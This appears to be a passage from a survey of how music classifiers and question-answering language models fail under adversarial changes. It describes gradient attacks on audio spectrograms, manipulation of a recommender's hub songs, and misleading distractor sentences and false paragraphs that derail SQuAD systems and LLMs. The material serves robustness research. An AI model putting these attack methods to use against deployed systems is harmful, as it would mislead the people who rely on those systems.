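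Qin and Lerch call tuning a confounding variable, and it may be one, if standard tuning is more common in some genres than in others. A simpler possible explanation for the dips is that the network was trained almost entirely on notes at standard frequencies, and so might do worse on the frequencies in between even if tuning had no connection with genre. Their experiment does not distinguish a misleading cue from a gap in the training data, and the same remedy would work for both. If tuning is a confound, however, some of the original 88.0 per cent came from tuning, whereas a gap in the data would not cast doubt on that score and would suggest worse results only on unusually tuned music.

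### Questions about music answered without the sound

Unlike a genre recogniser, a language model that answers written questions about a recording can get answers right by using the wording of the question and the answer options.

The simplest way to check whether a system uses the music is to remove it. In *Are you really listening?* (2025), Zang, O'Brien and colleagues did this with MuChoMusic, a test made up of four-option multiple-choice questions about recordings. Language models given only the text scored up to 56.4 per cent, where guessing would score 25 per cent. That matched or beat most of the models that also received the recording. Audio models given random noise instead of the music also scored well above guessing.

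An audio model might use the sound for some questions and the wording for others, so a text-only score of 56.4 per cent does not prove that it makes no use of the recording. Replacing the recording with noise is a more direct test because it examines the audio model itself. Both results mean that a score in the fifties on this benchmark is not evidence that a model uses the recording.

The researchers then redesigned the questions. They used the probabilities that text-only models assigned to the answers to measure how much each question depended on hearing the music, and generated new wrong answers that were harder to rule out from the text. On the resulting test, text-only models dropped to chance, and audio models did much worse with noise than with music. A good score on such a test shows that a model uses something in the recording, but it could still be the wrong thing, as it was for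 the systems that relied on speed or inaudible rumble. To detect that, researchers would have to alter one property of the recording at a time instead of replacing all of it with noise.

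## Music taggers under small changes to the sound

Sturm based each of the tests with speed and filters on a suspicion about what a system was using. Researchers who have a network's weights don't need such a suspicion, because they can calculate which small change to a recording is likely to affect the network's output most. They have mostly tried this on genre recognisers and instrument classifiers, which give each recording a single label. The evidence on taggers comes mainly from ordinary changes, such as a shift in pitch or added noise.

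### How a program finds a damaging change

During training, a program adjusts the weights and leaves the recordings alone. To find a damaging change, it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the recording. In 2015 Kereliuk and colleagues adapted to music a search developed for images, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. They capped the size of the change instead, and searched under the cap for the version to which the network would most confidently give a chosen wrong label k:

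minimise L(Z, k) subject to ‖Z − X‖ ≤ c.

Here X is the original spectrogram, Z the altered one and c the cap. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared values, so ‖Z − X‖ measures the total change. L is the cost function from training, calculated as if k were the right answer, so it is low when the network gives k a high probability.

Music adds a difficulty, because not every grid of numbers is the spectrogram of a sound. Neighbouring windows overlap by half, so almost every moment of a recording affects two columns of the spectrogram. If the program changes one column alone, there may be no sound that would produce the result. The search therefore includes a projection, which replaces the altered spectrogram with that of a real sound:

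1. Calculate how the cost for label k depends on each value in the spectrogram, and move every value slightly in the direction that lowers it.
2. Set any negative values to zero, since a sound cannot have less than no energy at a frequency.
3. Combine the new values with the phases of the original recording (the position of each wave within its cycle), turn the result into sound, and compute the spectrogram of that sound.
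4. If the total change is now larger than the cap, scale it down to the cap.
5. Stop if the network's average confidence in k has reached a set level, or after 100 rounds. Otherwise go back to the first step.

### Signal-to-noise ratio

Researchers usually give the size of the change as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels (dB), which compares the strength of the original with the strength of the change:

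SNR = 20 × log₁₀(‖X‖ / ‖Z − X‖).

A higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means a smaller change relative to the music. At 37.8 dB, the music's amplitude is about 78 times that of the change (10^(37.8/20) ≈ 78), so the change has about 1.3 per cent of the music's amplitude. At 9.6 dB it has about a third, and at 0 dB the two amplitudes are equal.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is a poor guide to what people hear. Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, asked 200 volunteers to rate how similar altered clips sounded to the originals. The correlation between SNR and the ratings was 0.18, and it rose to 0.26 when volunteers instead chose the closer of two altered clips. One reason is that a loud sound can mask a quieter one at similar frequencies, so the same amount of noise may be obvious in one passage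 and inaudible in another.

### Genre networks under attack

Kereliuk and colleagues tested two kinds of network on the Latin Music Database, with no artist in both the training and test sets. The first was fully connected, meaning that every value in one layer feeds every unit in the next. It classified each 46-millisecond window separately and averaged the results. The second was convolutional and took in 2.35 seconds at a time. In the harshest test, the program tried to make the network give a wrong answer every time, with at least 50 per cent confidence, and the cap on the size of the change was too loose to limit it much.

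| Network | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy under attack | Average SNR of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.63 | 0.03 | 37.8 dB |
| Fully connected, trained on altered recordings | 0.55 | 0.06 | 36.5 dB |
| Convolutional | 0.63 | 0.21 | 9.6 dB |
| Convolutional, trained on altered recordings | 0.56 | 0.21 | 9.7 dB |

The two networks scored the same on the original recordings, but the convolutional one was much harder to mislead. The changes that misled it were on average about 25 times as strong as those that misled the other network. They had a third of the music's strength, which is too strong to count as small. An attack that aimed for randomly chosen labels, with changes capped at 15 dB (18 per cent of the music's strength), lowered its accuracy only to 0.41. Kereliuk and colleagues did not know why it was more robust.

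Using a split of GTZAN with no artist in both the training and test sets, a program made slight changes to ten excerpts to try to get the network to give each one all ten genre labels in turn. It succeeded in every case but one. The network labelled the Rolling Stones' "Wild Horses" as each of the ten genres, including classical, metal and disco, depending on the change. The changes averaged 34.5 dB when the program required 50 per cent confidence and 26.8 dB when it required 90 per cent.

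A similar attack reduced a GTZAN system's accuracy from 49 per cent to the level of guessing. In that system, 500 decision trees made the final choice from values computed inside the network. The attack worked even though its search was designed to mislead only the network and did not take the trees into account.

Unlike the altered photographs in the image studies, these recordings sounded different from the originals. The largest differences were at high frequencies. Kereliuk and colleagues describe the changes as perceptible but very minor, and say that the pitches, rhythm, lyrics and instruments all stayed the same. The researchers judged this by ear and did not run a listening test, but there is little doubt that the original genre labels still applied, since a faint distortion would not make "Wild Horses" classical.

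### Attacks on the waveform and on a recommender

Prinz, Flexer and Widmer (2021), in *On End-to-End White-Box Adversarial Attacks in Music Information Retrieval*, avoided the problem of impossible spectrograms by including the conversion from sound to spectrogram in the calculation, so the program could adjust the waveform directly. They attacked a convolutional network that identified 12 instruments and voices, mostly from recordings of one instrument at a time. The network was right on 83.5 per cent of 200 recordings.

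One of their attacks lowered this to 9.4 per cent with changes averaging 43.0 dB. Random noise at 42.7 dB, which is slightly stronger, lowered it only to 78.5 per cent. The damage therefore depended far more on the pattern of the change than on its size. The result also shows that a convolutional design alone does not protect a network. At around 40 dB, listeners would usually notice either nothing or a quiet high-frequency noise.

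Prinz and colleagues also attacked a working music recommender with a catalogue of 15,750 songs. It summarised each song's timbre statistically, without a neural network, and recommended the five songs with the closest summaries. In such systems a few songs, called hubs, appear in many recommendation lists, while over a third of this catalogue never appeared in any. The attack altered songs to bring their summaries closer to that of a nearby hub. Beforehand, 644 songs each appeared in more than 25 lists. The attack brought another 6,381 songs, about 40 per cent of the catalogue, above that threshold, with changes averaging 39 dB. An artist paid by the play would have a motive to try this, but would need to know how the system worked, have its catalogue and be able to upload songs.

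Attackers do not always need such complete knowledge. In *MAIA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked a genre classifier using only its outputs. Their program silenced short chunks of a song one at a time to find those that most affected the label, then used a generative network to rewrite them. They report a success rate of 77.9 per cent, against 93.5 per cent with full access to the weights. But they also report that the classifier was still 60.1 and 46.6 per cent accurate after these attacks, respectively. These figures are hard to reconcile with the success rates, so the paper is better evidence that an attack without the weights is possible than of how often it works.

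### Training on altered recordings

Kereliuk and colleagues tried to protect the networks by adding altered recordings, with their correct labels, to the training data. Their full search for alterations was too slow to repeat throughout training, so they took a single step towards a randomly chosen label. As the table shows, both networks became less accurate on the original recordings and gained almost no protection.

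Their explanation is that a spectrogram contains so many values that harmful changes are densely packed around each recording. Training on a few of them leaves the network vulnerable to the others. They also draw on the idea that tiny changes to many input values can add up to a large change in the output.

Another possible reason is that the training examples were too weak. In a single-step attack by Prinz and colleagues on their instrument network, the changes had to be about 2.4 times as strong as the music to mislead the network on 153 of the 200 recordings. Attacks with many steps misled it as often with changes about 1 per cent as strong as the music. Learning to withstand single-step changes may therefore do little to help a network withstand more carefully directed ones.

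Later studies had more success. Liu, Sang and colleagues report that a set of attacks lowered an undefended genre classifier's accuracy from 82.8 to 3.5 per cent, counting the worst result for each recording. Ordinary training on altered music raised accuracy under attack to 33.0 per cent, and a version based on their model of human hearing raised it to 46.5 per cent. Both were still far below the accuracy on unaltered music.

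Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, trained networks to predict listeners' ratings of emotion in film music. Here, too, training on altered recordings, made with up to 50 steps each, clearly reduced the damage from attacks. They also tried a network designed so that people could see how it reached its ratings. It first estimated seven properties of the music, such as melodiousness and dissonance, then calculated the rating for each emotion as a weighted sum of them.

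Under attacks of roughly 32 to 37 dB, the interpretable network's errors grew much less than those of ordinary networks and about as much as those of networks trained on altered recordings. An otherwise identical network that had not learned the seven properties was fragile, so the layout alone does not explain the benefit. The extra data might explain it, because the interpretable network learned the properties from a collection of 5,000 rated excerpts, whereas the others learned only from a collection of 360. For unaltered music, the interpretable network's predictions agreed slightly less well with listeners (a correlation of 0.67, against 0.70 and 0.73 for the two ordinary networks). Hoedt and colleagues tested only one design on one task.

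### Taggers under ordinary changes

Most recordings have no attacker. They differ in pitch, speed, loudness and background noise for other reasons, and a useful tagger has to cope with that. Won and colleagues made four such changes to test recordings and gave them to six taggers that had not seen the changes in training:

- Pitch shift moved the music up or down by one semitone.
- Time stretching made it 41 per cent longer or 29 per cent shorter.
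- Dynamic range compression reduced the difference between loud and quiet passages, using standard settings for speech and for music.
- White noise, a steady hiss, replaced either 10 or 40 per cent of the mix. If the music and the hiss were equally strong beforehand, these mixtures have SNRs of about 19 and 3.5 dB.

Compression did the least harm and the heavier noise the most. The taggers differed in their other weaknesses:

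| Tagger | Input | ROC-AUC on unaltered MagnaTagATune clips | Behaviour under the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic CNN | 5 seconds, with related frequencies stacked together | 0.913 | Best overall, except under heavy noise |
| Short-chunk CNN | Mel spectrogram of 3.7 seconds | 0.913 | Good, but generally behind Harmonic CNN |
| Musicnn | Mel spectrogram of 3 seconds | 0.911 | Robust to time stretching, weak under pitch shift |
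| Sample-level CNN | Waveform of 3.7 seconds | 0.910 | Good under light noise, poor under heavy noise |

Won and colleagues don't single out a weakness in the other two, a fully convolutional network and one that uses attention. The scores of the four taggers in the table differ by less than 0.003 on unaltered clips, so the standard test doesn't show which one to choose for noisy recordings or music at an unusual pitch.

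Musicnn surprisingly has trouble with changes in pitch, even though its designers meant part of it to ignore pitch. The network keeps only each first-layer filter's highest response across all frequencies, so a timbre should produce a similar result at any pitch. Won and colleagues suspect that this step stopped the network from learning descriptions that generalise, but they did not test this.

Their pitch test may also have been too easy. It shifted recordings only by whole semitones, where Qin and Lerch found local peaks in their genre network's accuracy. A recording half a semitone out of tune could be harder to tag.

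An average over 50 tags can also hide a serious failure. If the ROC-AUC for one tag fell from 0.9 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing, the average would fall by only 0.008.

### Changes that could alter the right tag

Some of the lost points may not come from tagging errors, because time stretching can change whether the tag "slow" or "fast" applies, and compression could make "quiet" doubtful.

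*Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) points out that pitch shifting changes the key of the music and time stretching changes its tempo. This limits augmentation as a remedy for brittleness, because a network trained to ignore changes of tempo may become worse at reporting tempo. The paper deals with this loss of information in networks whose training makes them insensitive to altered recordings.

It is harder to tell whether a changed mood tag is a mistake, because heavy distortion can make a gentle guitar piece sound aggressive. Only listeners could judge at what point the tag should change. *Exploring How Audio Effects Alter Emotion with Foundation Models* (2025) describes how networks used for emotion recognition respond as effects such as distortion, chorus and delay become stronger. In one of these networks, CLAP, the internal representation of the music moved a long way in a systematic direction.

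### Learned representations of music

Many recent music taggers build on a large network already trained on other audio. The network turns each recording into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a small classifier learns to assign tags from the embeddings. Noise that disrupts the embedding can disrupt every classifier that uses it.

Plachouras, Benetos and Pauwels (2025), in *Learning Music Audio Representations With Limited Data*, tested five such networks on MagnaTagATune. They trained the small classifiers on embeddings of clean music, then added white noise as strong as the music (0 dB) to the test clips. All five did significantly worse, even after training on the full dataset. Musicnn's performance dropped the most and that of AST, a transformer, the least. But AST was the weakest on clean music in most of the comparisons, so it may still be a poor choice.

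Plachouras and colleagues think this noise would probably not affect people's performance, although they did not test any people. Noise at 0 dB is very noticeable, but they point out that it sometimes occurs in archive recordings and when someone uses a phone to identify a song in a noisy place.

They also found that two of the networks reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.86 with random weights when only the small classifier on top was trained. The best tagger in Won and colleagues' comparison scored 0.913 on the same dataset. A fall of 0.05 under noise would therefore remove most of a leading tagger's advantage over an untrained network with a trained classifier.

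Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pre-trained Audio Embeddings to Common Effects*, looked for a simple correction. They applied volume changes, filtering, reverberation and reduced digital resolution to 6,705 short excerpts labelled with 11 instruments. Instrument recognition usually got worse as an effect became stronger. For most effects, they could find a direction u along which the embedding v moved steadily as the effect grew. Removing that direction should cancel the effect if nothing else has changed:

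v′ = v − (u · v)u, where u has length 1.

The correction seldom helped. Its best versions often raised ROC-AUC by 0.003 to 0.01 but sometimes lowered it by as much. The effects had also moved the embeddings in many other directions, which varied between recordings.

### Evidence on current systems

There is very little direct evidence about the taggers of 2026. Won and colleagues compared designs from 2020 or earlier, and Plachouras and colleagues trained their networks on at most about 8,000 minutes of music. The attacks mostly concern genre, instruments or emotion. None of these experiments tests a language model that takes a recording as input and generates its own tags.

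Studies of related tasks suggest that newer designs still have this problem. In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (2026), Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues attacked a modern audio transformer and an older convolutional network with filters that make each frequency band slightly louder or quieter throughout a recording. A different microphone or room can have a similar effect. The attack can adjust only 128 numbers for the transformer and 64 for the convolutional network, instead of every value in the spectrogram, yet slight filters substantially reduced accuracy on instruments, spoken words and everyday sounds. Training on filtered recordings helped, but it slightly reduced accuracy on unfiltered ones and took up to ten times as long.

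Ordinary noise also still makes computer-generated songs harder to detect. The main system in *Beyond Artifacts* (2026) classified 95.4 per cent of unaltered songs correctly. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points when the songs were stretched in time and by 9.6 points when noise was added. *Unified Music Identification for Tracks and Versions* (2026) reports finding no earlier systematic study of robustness in systems that recognise cover versions and live recordings of a song.

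## Question answering with a misleading sentence added

Jia and Liang kept every word of the paragraph and the question, and added one sentence at the end of the paragraph. They avoided the middle because an insertion there could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. The right answer was still where the system had found it before, whereas noise and filters change the evidence that a music tagger has to work with.

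### How a program writes a distractor

Their main program, AddSent, turns the question into a statement about something else. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it works as follows:

1. It changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites from a dictionary database, and names and numbers with the nearest word in a collection of word vectors, where words used in similar contexts lie close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
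2. It supplies a false answer of the same type as the right one. There are 26 types, such as person or date, each with a fixed false answer. Here the answer is "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Online workers repair the result. Five of them correct the grammar independently, and three others reject any version that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

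AddSent then tries each approved sentence on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If no sentence is approved, it leaves the example unchanged.

A statement about NBC and foreign distribution cannot answer a question about ABC and domestic distribution, however similar the two look. Jia and Liang checked 100 of the sentences that had misled one system and found only one that a reader could take as an answer. In that sentence, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which means nearly the same thing.

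A variant called AddOneSent adds one approved sentence at random, without consulting the system. Another, AddAny, ignores grammar. It starts from ten random common words and improves them one position at a time. For each position it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that minimises the system's expected score:

expected score = Σ P(a) × F1(a, right answer).

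The sum runs over the possible answers a, and P(a) is the probability that the system assigns to each. The search stops when the system's most probable answer shares no words with the right one, or after a fixed number of passes. The result is gibberish, such as question words in no order. AddCommon runs the same search but uses only common words, not words from the question.

### Scores with and without the distractor

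Jia and Liang drew 1,000 questions at random from SQuAD's development set. They developed the programs on two designs of recurrent network, Match-LSTM and BiDAF, each in a single version and an ensemble that combines several networks. These are the F1 scores:

| Text added | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 92.6 |
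| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 | – |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 | – |

The four systems averaged 6.7 under AddAny, but its gibberish was partly tailored to each system. The words that reduced the BiDAF ensemble to 2.7 left the two Match-LSTM systems at about 50. AddSent's grammatical sentences did nearly as much harm to other systems as to the one they were chosen for.

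Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on twelve published systems that they had not used during development. Across all sixteen systems, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Even the best system under AddSent, a version of the neural network Mnemonic Reader, fell from 78.5 to 46.6. The simple statistical baseline from SQuAD's first release fell from 50.4 to 23.2, so the weakness is not confined to neural networks.

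With AddOneSent, the sixteen systems averaged about 46.6. A random distractor therefore causes roughly three quarters of the drop seen with AddSent, without any search for the most damaging sentence. AddOneSent also allows the fairest comparison with people, who lost 3.4 points while the systems lost about 29. People lost more under AddSent, mostly because a worst-case score includes more of their ordinary mistakes. When AddSent turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6 per cent of the time for the four main systems and 27.3 per cent of the time for people, which supports this explanation.

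### Which answers survived, and what retraining achieved

The systems were more likely to keep the right answer when the question shared an exact phrase with the original paragraph. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly under AddSent, 41.5 per cent had four consecutive words in common with the paragraph, compared with 21.0 per cent of those it then got wrong.

The ensemble also succeeded more often on short questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7 per cent of its successes and 11.8 per cent of its failures. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, which still leaves many words for the distractor to share with a long question but may remove most of its resemblance to a short one. Both patterns would be expected if the ensemble chose between the true evidence and the distractor by how closely each matches the question's wording.

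Jia and Liang tested training on distractors as a remedy. They ran the first three steps of AddSent on every training example and retrained the single BiDAF network on the original and altered examples together. Its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on unaltered paragraphs fell slightly, from 75.8 to 75.1.

They then changed the test slightly, putting the distractor at the beginning of the paragraph and using a new set of false answers, with "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". The retrained network scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the network trained without distractors. The retrained network had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a few stock answers. Training translation networks on a single kind of misspelling had the same narrow benefit.

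### Matching words and answer types

The answer to a "who" question should be a person, and the sentence containing it usually repeats some of the question's words. A system can therefore do well on SQuAD by looking for a phrase of the right type near words from the question. AddSent's distractors also contain such a phrase near words from the question. A system misled by them shows overstability, for example by treating a statement about NBC as if it were about ABC.

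AddCommon fits this explanation less well. Its search does not deliberately borrow words from the question, yet it still lowered the four systems' scores by almost 30 points, so some of the harm from searched strings of words must have another cause.

For ordinary distractors, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, tested the word-matching account more directly. They measured how much each word of a question contributed to a network's answer. Their method starts from an empty question x′, moves in small steps to the real question x, and adds up the effect of each word i on the probability F of the answer along the way:

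contribution of word i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

They applied this to 1,000 AddSent examples that a newer SQuAD network had answered correctly before the misleading sentence was added. The added sentence misled the network in 508 of them. It failed to do so 63 per cent of the time when it lacked a noun or adjective that had contributed strongly to the original answer, and 40 per cent of the time otherwise. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", a sentence calling Jeff Dean the mayor of Bracco did not mislead the network. When the researchers changed "Bracco" to "Melfi", the network gave the wrong answer, even though the sentence still described a mayor and not a count.

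If a system depends on only a few words of the question, deleting the others should leave its answer unchanged. Mudrakarta and colleagues found this with a network that answers questions about photographs. It kept more than half of its 61.1 per cent accuracy when they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions. The network could achieve much of this by guessing from the picture, since it kept 44 per cent of its accuracy with no question at all. The problem is clearer in a single example, where the network correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, and gave the same answer when asked how spherical they were.

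Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, ran a deletion test on SQuAD itself. They defined the importance of a word as the confidence that the network loses without it:

importance of xᵢ = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ),

where f(y | x) is the probability of the answer y given the question x. Their program deletes unimportant words one after another for as long as the answer stays exactly the same. On average it could cut a question to 2.3 words. One question, about what Tesla spent Astor's money on, shrank to the word "did". The network still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

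On 200 questions that the network had answered correctly, people's F1 score fell from 80.6 with the full question to 31.7 with a shortened version.

The shortened questions have no right answer to preserve, so answering them is not brittleness in the sense used here. The network also could not decline to answer, and the program searched for deletions that did not change the answer. The earliest deletions are the most informative. One paragraph names the places where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl. When the program shortened the question of where the Broncos practised, it deleted "Broncos" first. The question then no longer indicated which team it was about, but the network still chose the Broncos' practice ground with about the same confidence.

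*How much should you ask?* (2018) reports that question answering systems don't need a question to be grammatical as long as it contains the keywords. This related result is harder to count as a fault, because people often type bare keywords into a search engine and want an answer.

These studies might suggest that the systems hardly use the question or the paragraph. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested this by training networks on data with one or the other replaced by unrelated or random text. On some datasets, scores fell surprisingly little. The Children's Book Test asks for a word missing from a story's 21st sentence. When that word was a name, a network without the preceding 20 sentences got 50.6 per cent right, compared with 74.9 per cent for one that had them. In Who-did-What, which asks for a person's name missing from a passage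 about a news article, a network scored 52.2 per cent without the question and 67.0 per cent with it.

On SQuAD, by contrast, the F1 score was 79.1 with both the question and the paragraph, 14.8 without the question and 4.0 without the paragraph. A SQuAD system therefore has to use both, but its weakness is that it matches them loosely.

### Questions that the paragraph does not answer

Every question in the original SQuAD has an answer in its paragraph, which encourages loose matching. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) removed this guarantee in a new version, SQuAD 2.0, for which online workers wrote 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible answer of the right type. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty. The paragraph mentions the treaty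 without naming it, but it also mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which is a plausible but wrong answer.

A system now has to decide whether the paragraph supports any answer, and it gets full credit on unanswerable questions only for declining to answer. The best of three systems scored an F1 of 66.3, compared with 89.5 for people. The same design had scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD. A system that always declined would have scored 48.9. When the best system answered an unanswerable question, about half of its answers were exactly the plausible phrase that the workers had in mind. The same was true of people, though they made far fewer errors.

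The systems did much better on unanswerable questions written by a program than on those written by people. The best score on two program-written sets was at least 15 points above the best on SQuAD 2.0's development set, and in each case the systems had trained on the same kind of question they were tested on. This helps explain why retraining on AddSent looked so successful at first. A program's distractors share regularities that a network can learn without getting any better at reading comprehension.

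Scores on SQuAD 2.0 soon rose. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) describes a 2019 system, built on BERT, that reached 83 per cent. BERT is a transformer pretrained on a large body of general text, but this pretraining did not remove the weakness to distractors. In *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019) found that BERT trained on ordinary SQuAD questions scored 82.7 on unaltered examples and 48.8 on examples with a misleading change of meaning.

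They also showed that reducing overstability can make a system oversensitive. Training BERT only on misleading examples raised its score on them to 77.8, but its score on questions or evidence reworded with synonyms fell to 26.4, from 73.1 after ordinary training. One likely reason is that the training set included unanswerable questions, and most models learned to decline to answer too often. Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem by adjusting the network's answer probabilities with dictionary knowledge, such as whether two words are synonyms or opposites. With this adjustment, BERT trained on the same misleading examples scored 86.1 on misleading examples and 66.1 on reworded ones.

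### Irrelevant facts in arithmetic problems

Large language models need no training on SQuAD, so they might not have weaknesses that come from its design. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, tested this with school arithmetic. They took 100 problems that a model could solve with at least one style of prompt and made many versions of each by adding one irrelevant sentence. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the model must find Jessica's age. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father.

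With a prompt that demonstrated step-by-step working, OpenAI's Codex model solved 95.0 per cent of the original problems and 72.4 per cent of the altered ones. It solved 63.1 per cent when the added sentence was on the problem's own topic and 80.7 per cent when it was on another topic. Added sentences that shared names with the problem also did more harm. In one problem, Maria buys a bar of soap every two months, and the added sentence says that a neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. With another style of prompt, the model wrote that Maria buys soap every ten months, an error much like the failures on SQuAD.

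Only 6 per cent of the problems were answered correctly with every distractor tried. But each problem had about 40 versions, so even independent errors on 5 per cent of versions would leave only 13 per cent of problems answered correctly in every version.

Simple changes recovered some of the loss. Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information raised its score from 72.4 to 77.8 per cent. Taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1 per cent.

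Training with distractors may help more durably than it did with BiDAF. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built arithmetic problems with precisely controlled amounts of irrelevant material. This material led models to choose the wrong steps and to make arithmetic mistakes. Training with strong distractors improved performance even on problems unlike those in training.

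Extra text can also help. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gave a small language model an unfinished sentence about the language that people in Argentina speak. The model's most likely continuations included "love" and "football". When the prompt began with a sentence saying that Russian is the main language of Russia, they shifted to words such as "Spanish". The added sentence made clear what kind of answer the prompt called for, though it did not contain the answer.

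### Plausible false paragraphs

By 2024, distractors that merely shared words with the question misled models much less than before. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested three open language models on an older set of these distractors, which had been effective against earlier systems on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. The language models' scores stayed level or rose slightly.

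Bhuiya and colleagues therefore built distractors that form a complete but false chain of facts. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game by Bally Midway. The true paragraphs identify the game as *Spy Hunter* and the remake's creator as Adam Dawes. A program using GPT-4 wrote two more paragraphs, about an invented 1983 game from Atari and its 2003 remake by "Jonathan Fields". The invented game conflicts with the question only in the name of the company, and GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields".

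The false paragraphs replaced other irrelevant ones, so the text did not become longer. GPT-3.5's F1 fell from 77.2 to 52.7. On a smaller sample of 250 questions, GPT-4 fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two false paragraphs, and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four. A connected chain of false paragraphs hurt the three open models more than the same number of unconnected ones, while for GPT-3.5 the unconnected ones did slightly more harm. Language models had become better at rejecting a sentence that resembles the question, but they could still miss the one detail that rules out a convincing passage.

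### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, which should give them a chance to notice such details. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven of them on eleven datasets. They added either a random document, a random conversation, or a misleading text that a language model had written for the particular question. These are some of the scores on MuSiQue, which poses multi-step questions about documents, and on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems:

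| Model | MuSiQue, nothing added | MuSiQue, random document | MuSiQue, misleading text | AIME25, nothing added | AIME25, misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 | 87.7 | 83.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 | 93.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 | 76.0 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 | 82.7 | 59.3 |

Scores without distractors did not reliably predict scores with them. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best MuSiQue score without distractors but lost 50 points when they were added, while it lost fewer than five points on mathematics. DeepSeek's model showed the opposite pattern.

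The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 80 per cent, needs careful interpretation because it is for the lowest-scoring model and uses a harmonic mean, which a single score near zero can drag down. One of that model's scores, for using software tools to serve retail customers, fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The model's ordinary average over the eleven datasets fell from 48.5 to 26.8, which is still a large loss of about 45 per cent.

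More reasoning did not protect the models. As distractors became more similar to the question, the models' reasoning grew longer and their accuracy fell, though confusion may have caused the extra length rather than resulted from it. Instructions and ordinary training on noisy examples mostly failed to help. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, did better. It raised a small Qwen model's average score on misleading text from 24.6 to 31.5 when only right answers were rewarded, and to 33.4 when picking out the useful information was rewarded too.

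All seven models date from 2025. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger, and these results don't show how easily a misleading document would distract them.

### Whether distractors make the questions harder for people too

Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also made some children, and even adults, significantly less accurate at solving problems. School arithmetic problems rarely contain facts that aren't needed for the solution, so a pupil who tries to use every number is following a sensible rule. If a language model's score falls when such facts are added, this is therefore only weak evidence that it reads less carefully than a person.

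Bhuiya and colleagues tested the false paragraphs of 2024 on five college-educated people, who answered 49 of the altered questions using only the relevant lines from the true and false paragraphs. On average the participants got 70.6 per cent right, and some said the answers were "a bit tricky" to find. Combining their votes raised the figure to 84.6 per cent. The researchers conclude that the distractors are not an issue for people, but the study cannot show this, because nobody answered the same questions without the false lines. The study does support the validity of the test, because for 47 of the 49 questions at least one person found the right answer, and the researchers found a real contradiction in only one of the five questions that several participants had flagged.

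The objection is weak against the original SQuAD result, because people and systems faced distractors made in the same way and the systems lost more than eight times as many points. It also matters little to someone who uses a language model to answer questions from search results, where documents about similar companies, people and years naturally tend to appear together. That user needs the model to keep them apart, even if a hurried human reader would confuse them.

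## Answers that change when the question is reworded

A question answering system is oversensitive when it gives different answers to questions that mean the same thing. The opposite failure is treating different meanings as the same, as when a system mistakes a statement about NBC for one about ABC. In 2018, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues showed that simple rewriting rules could change a system's answers. Each rule makes the same change to every question it fits, such as shortening "what is" to "what's". In 2019, Gan and Ng tested question answering systems on paraphrased questions, where the wording varies more freely.

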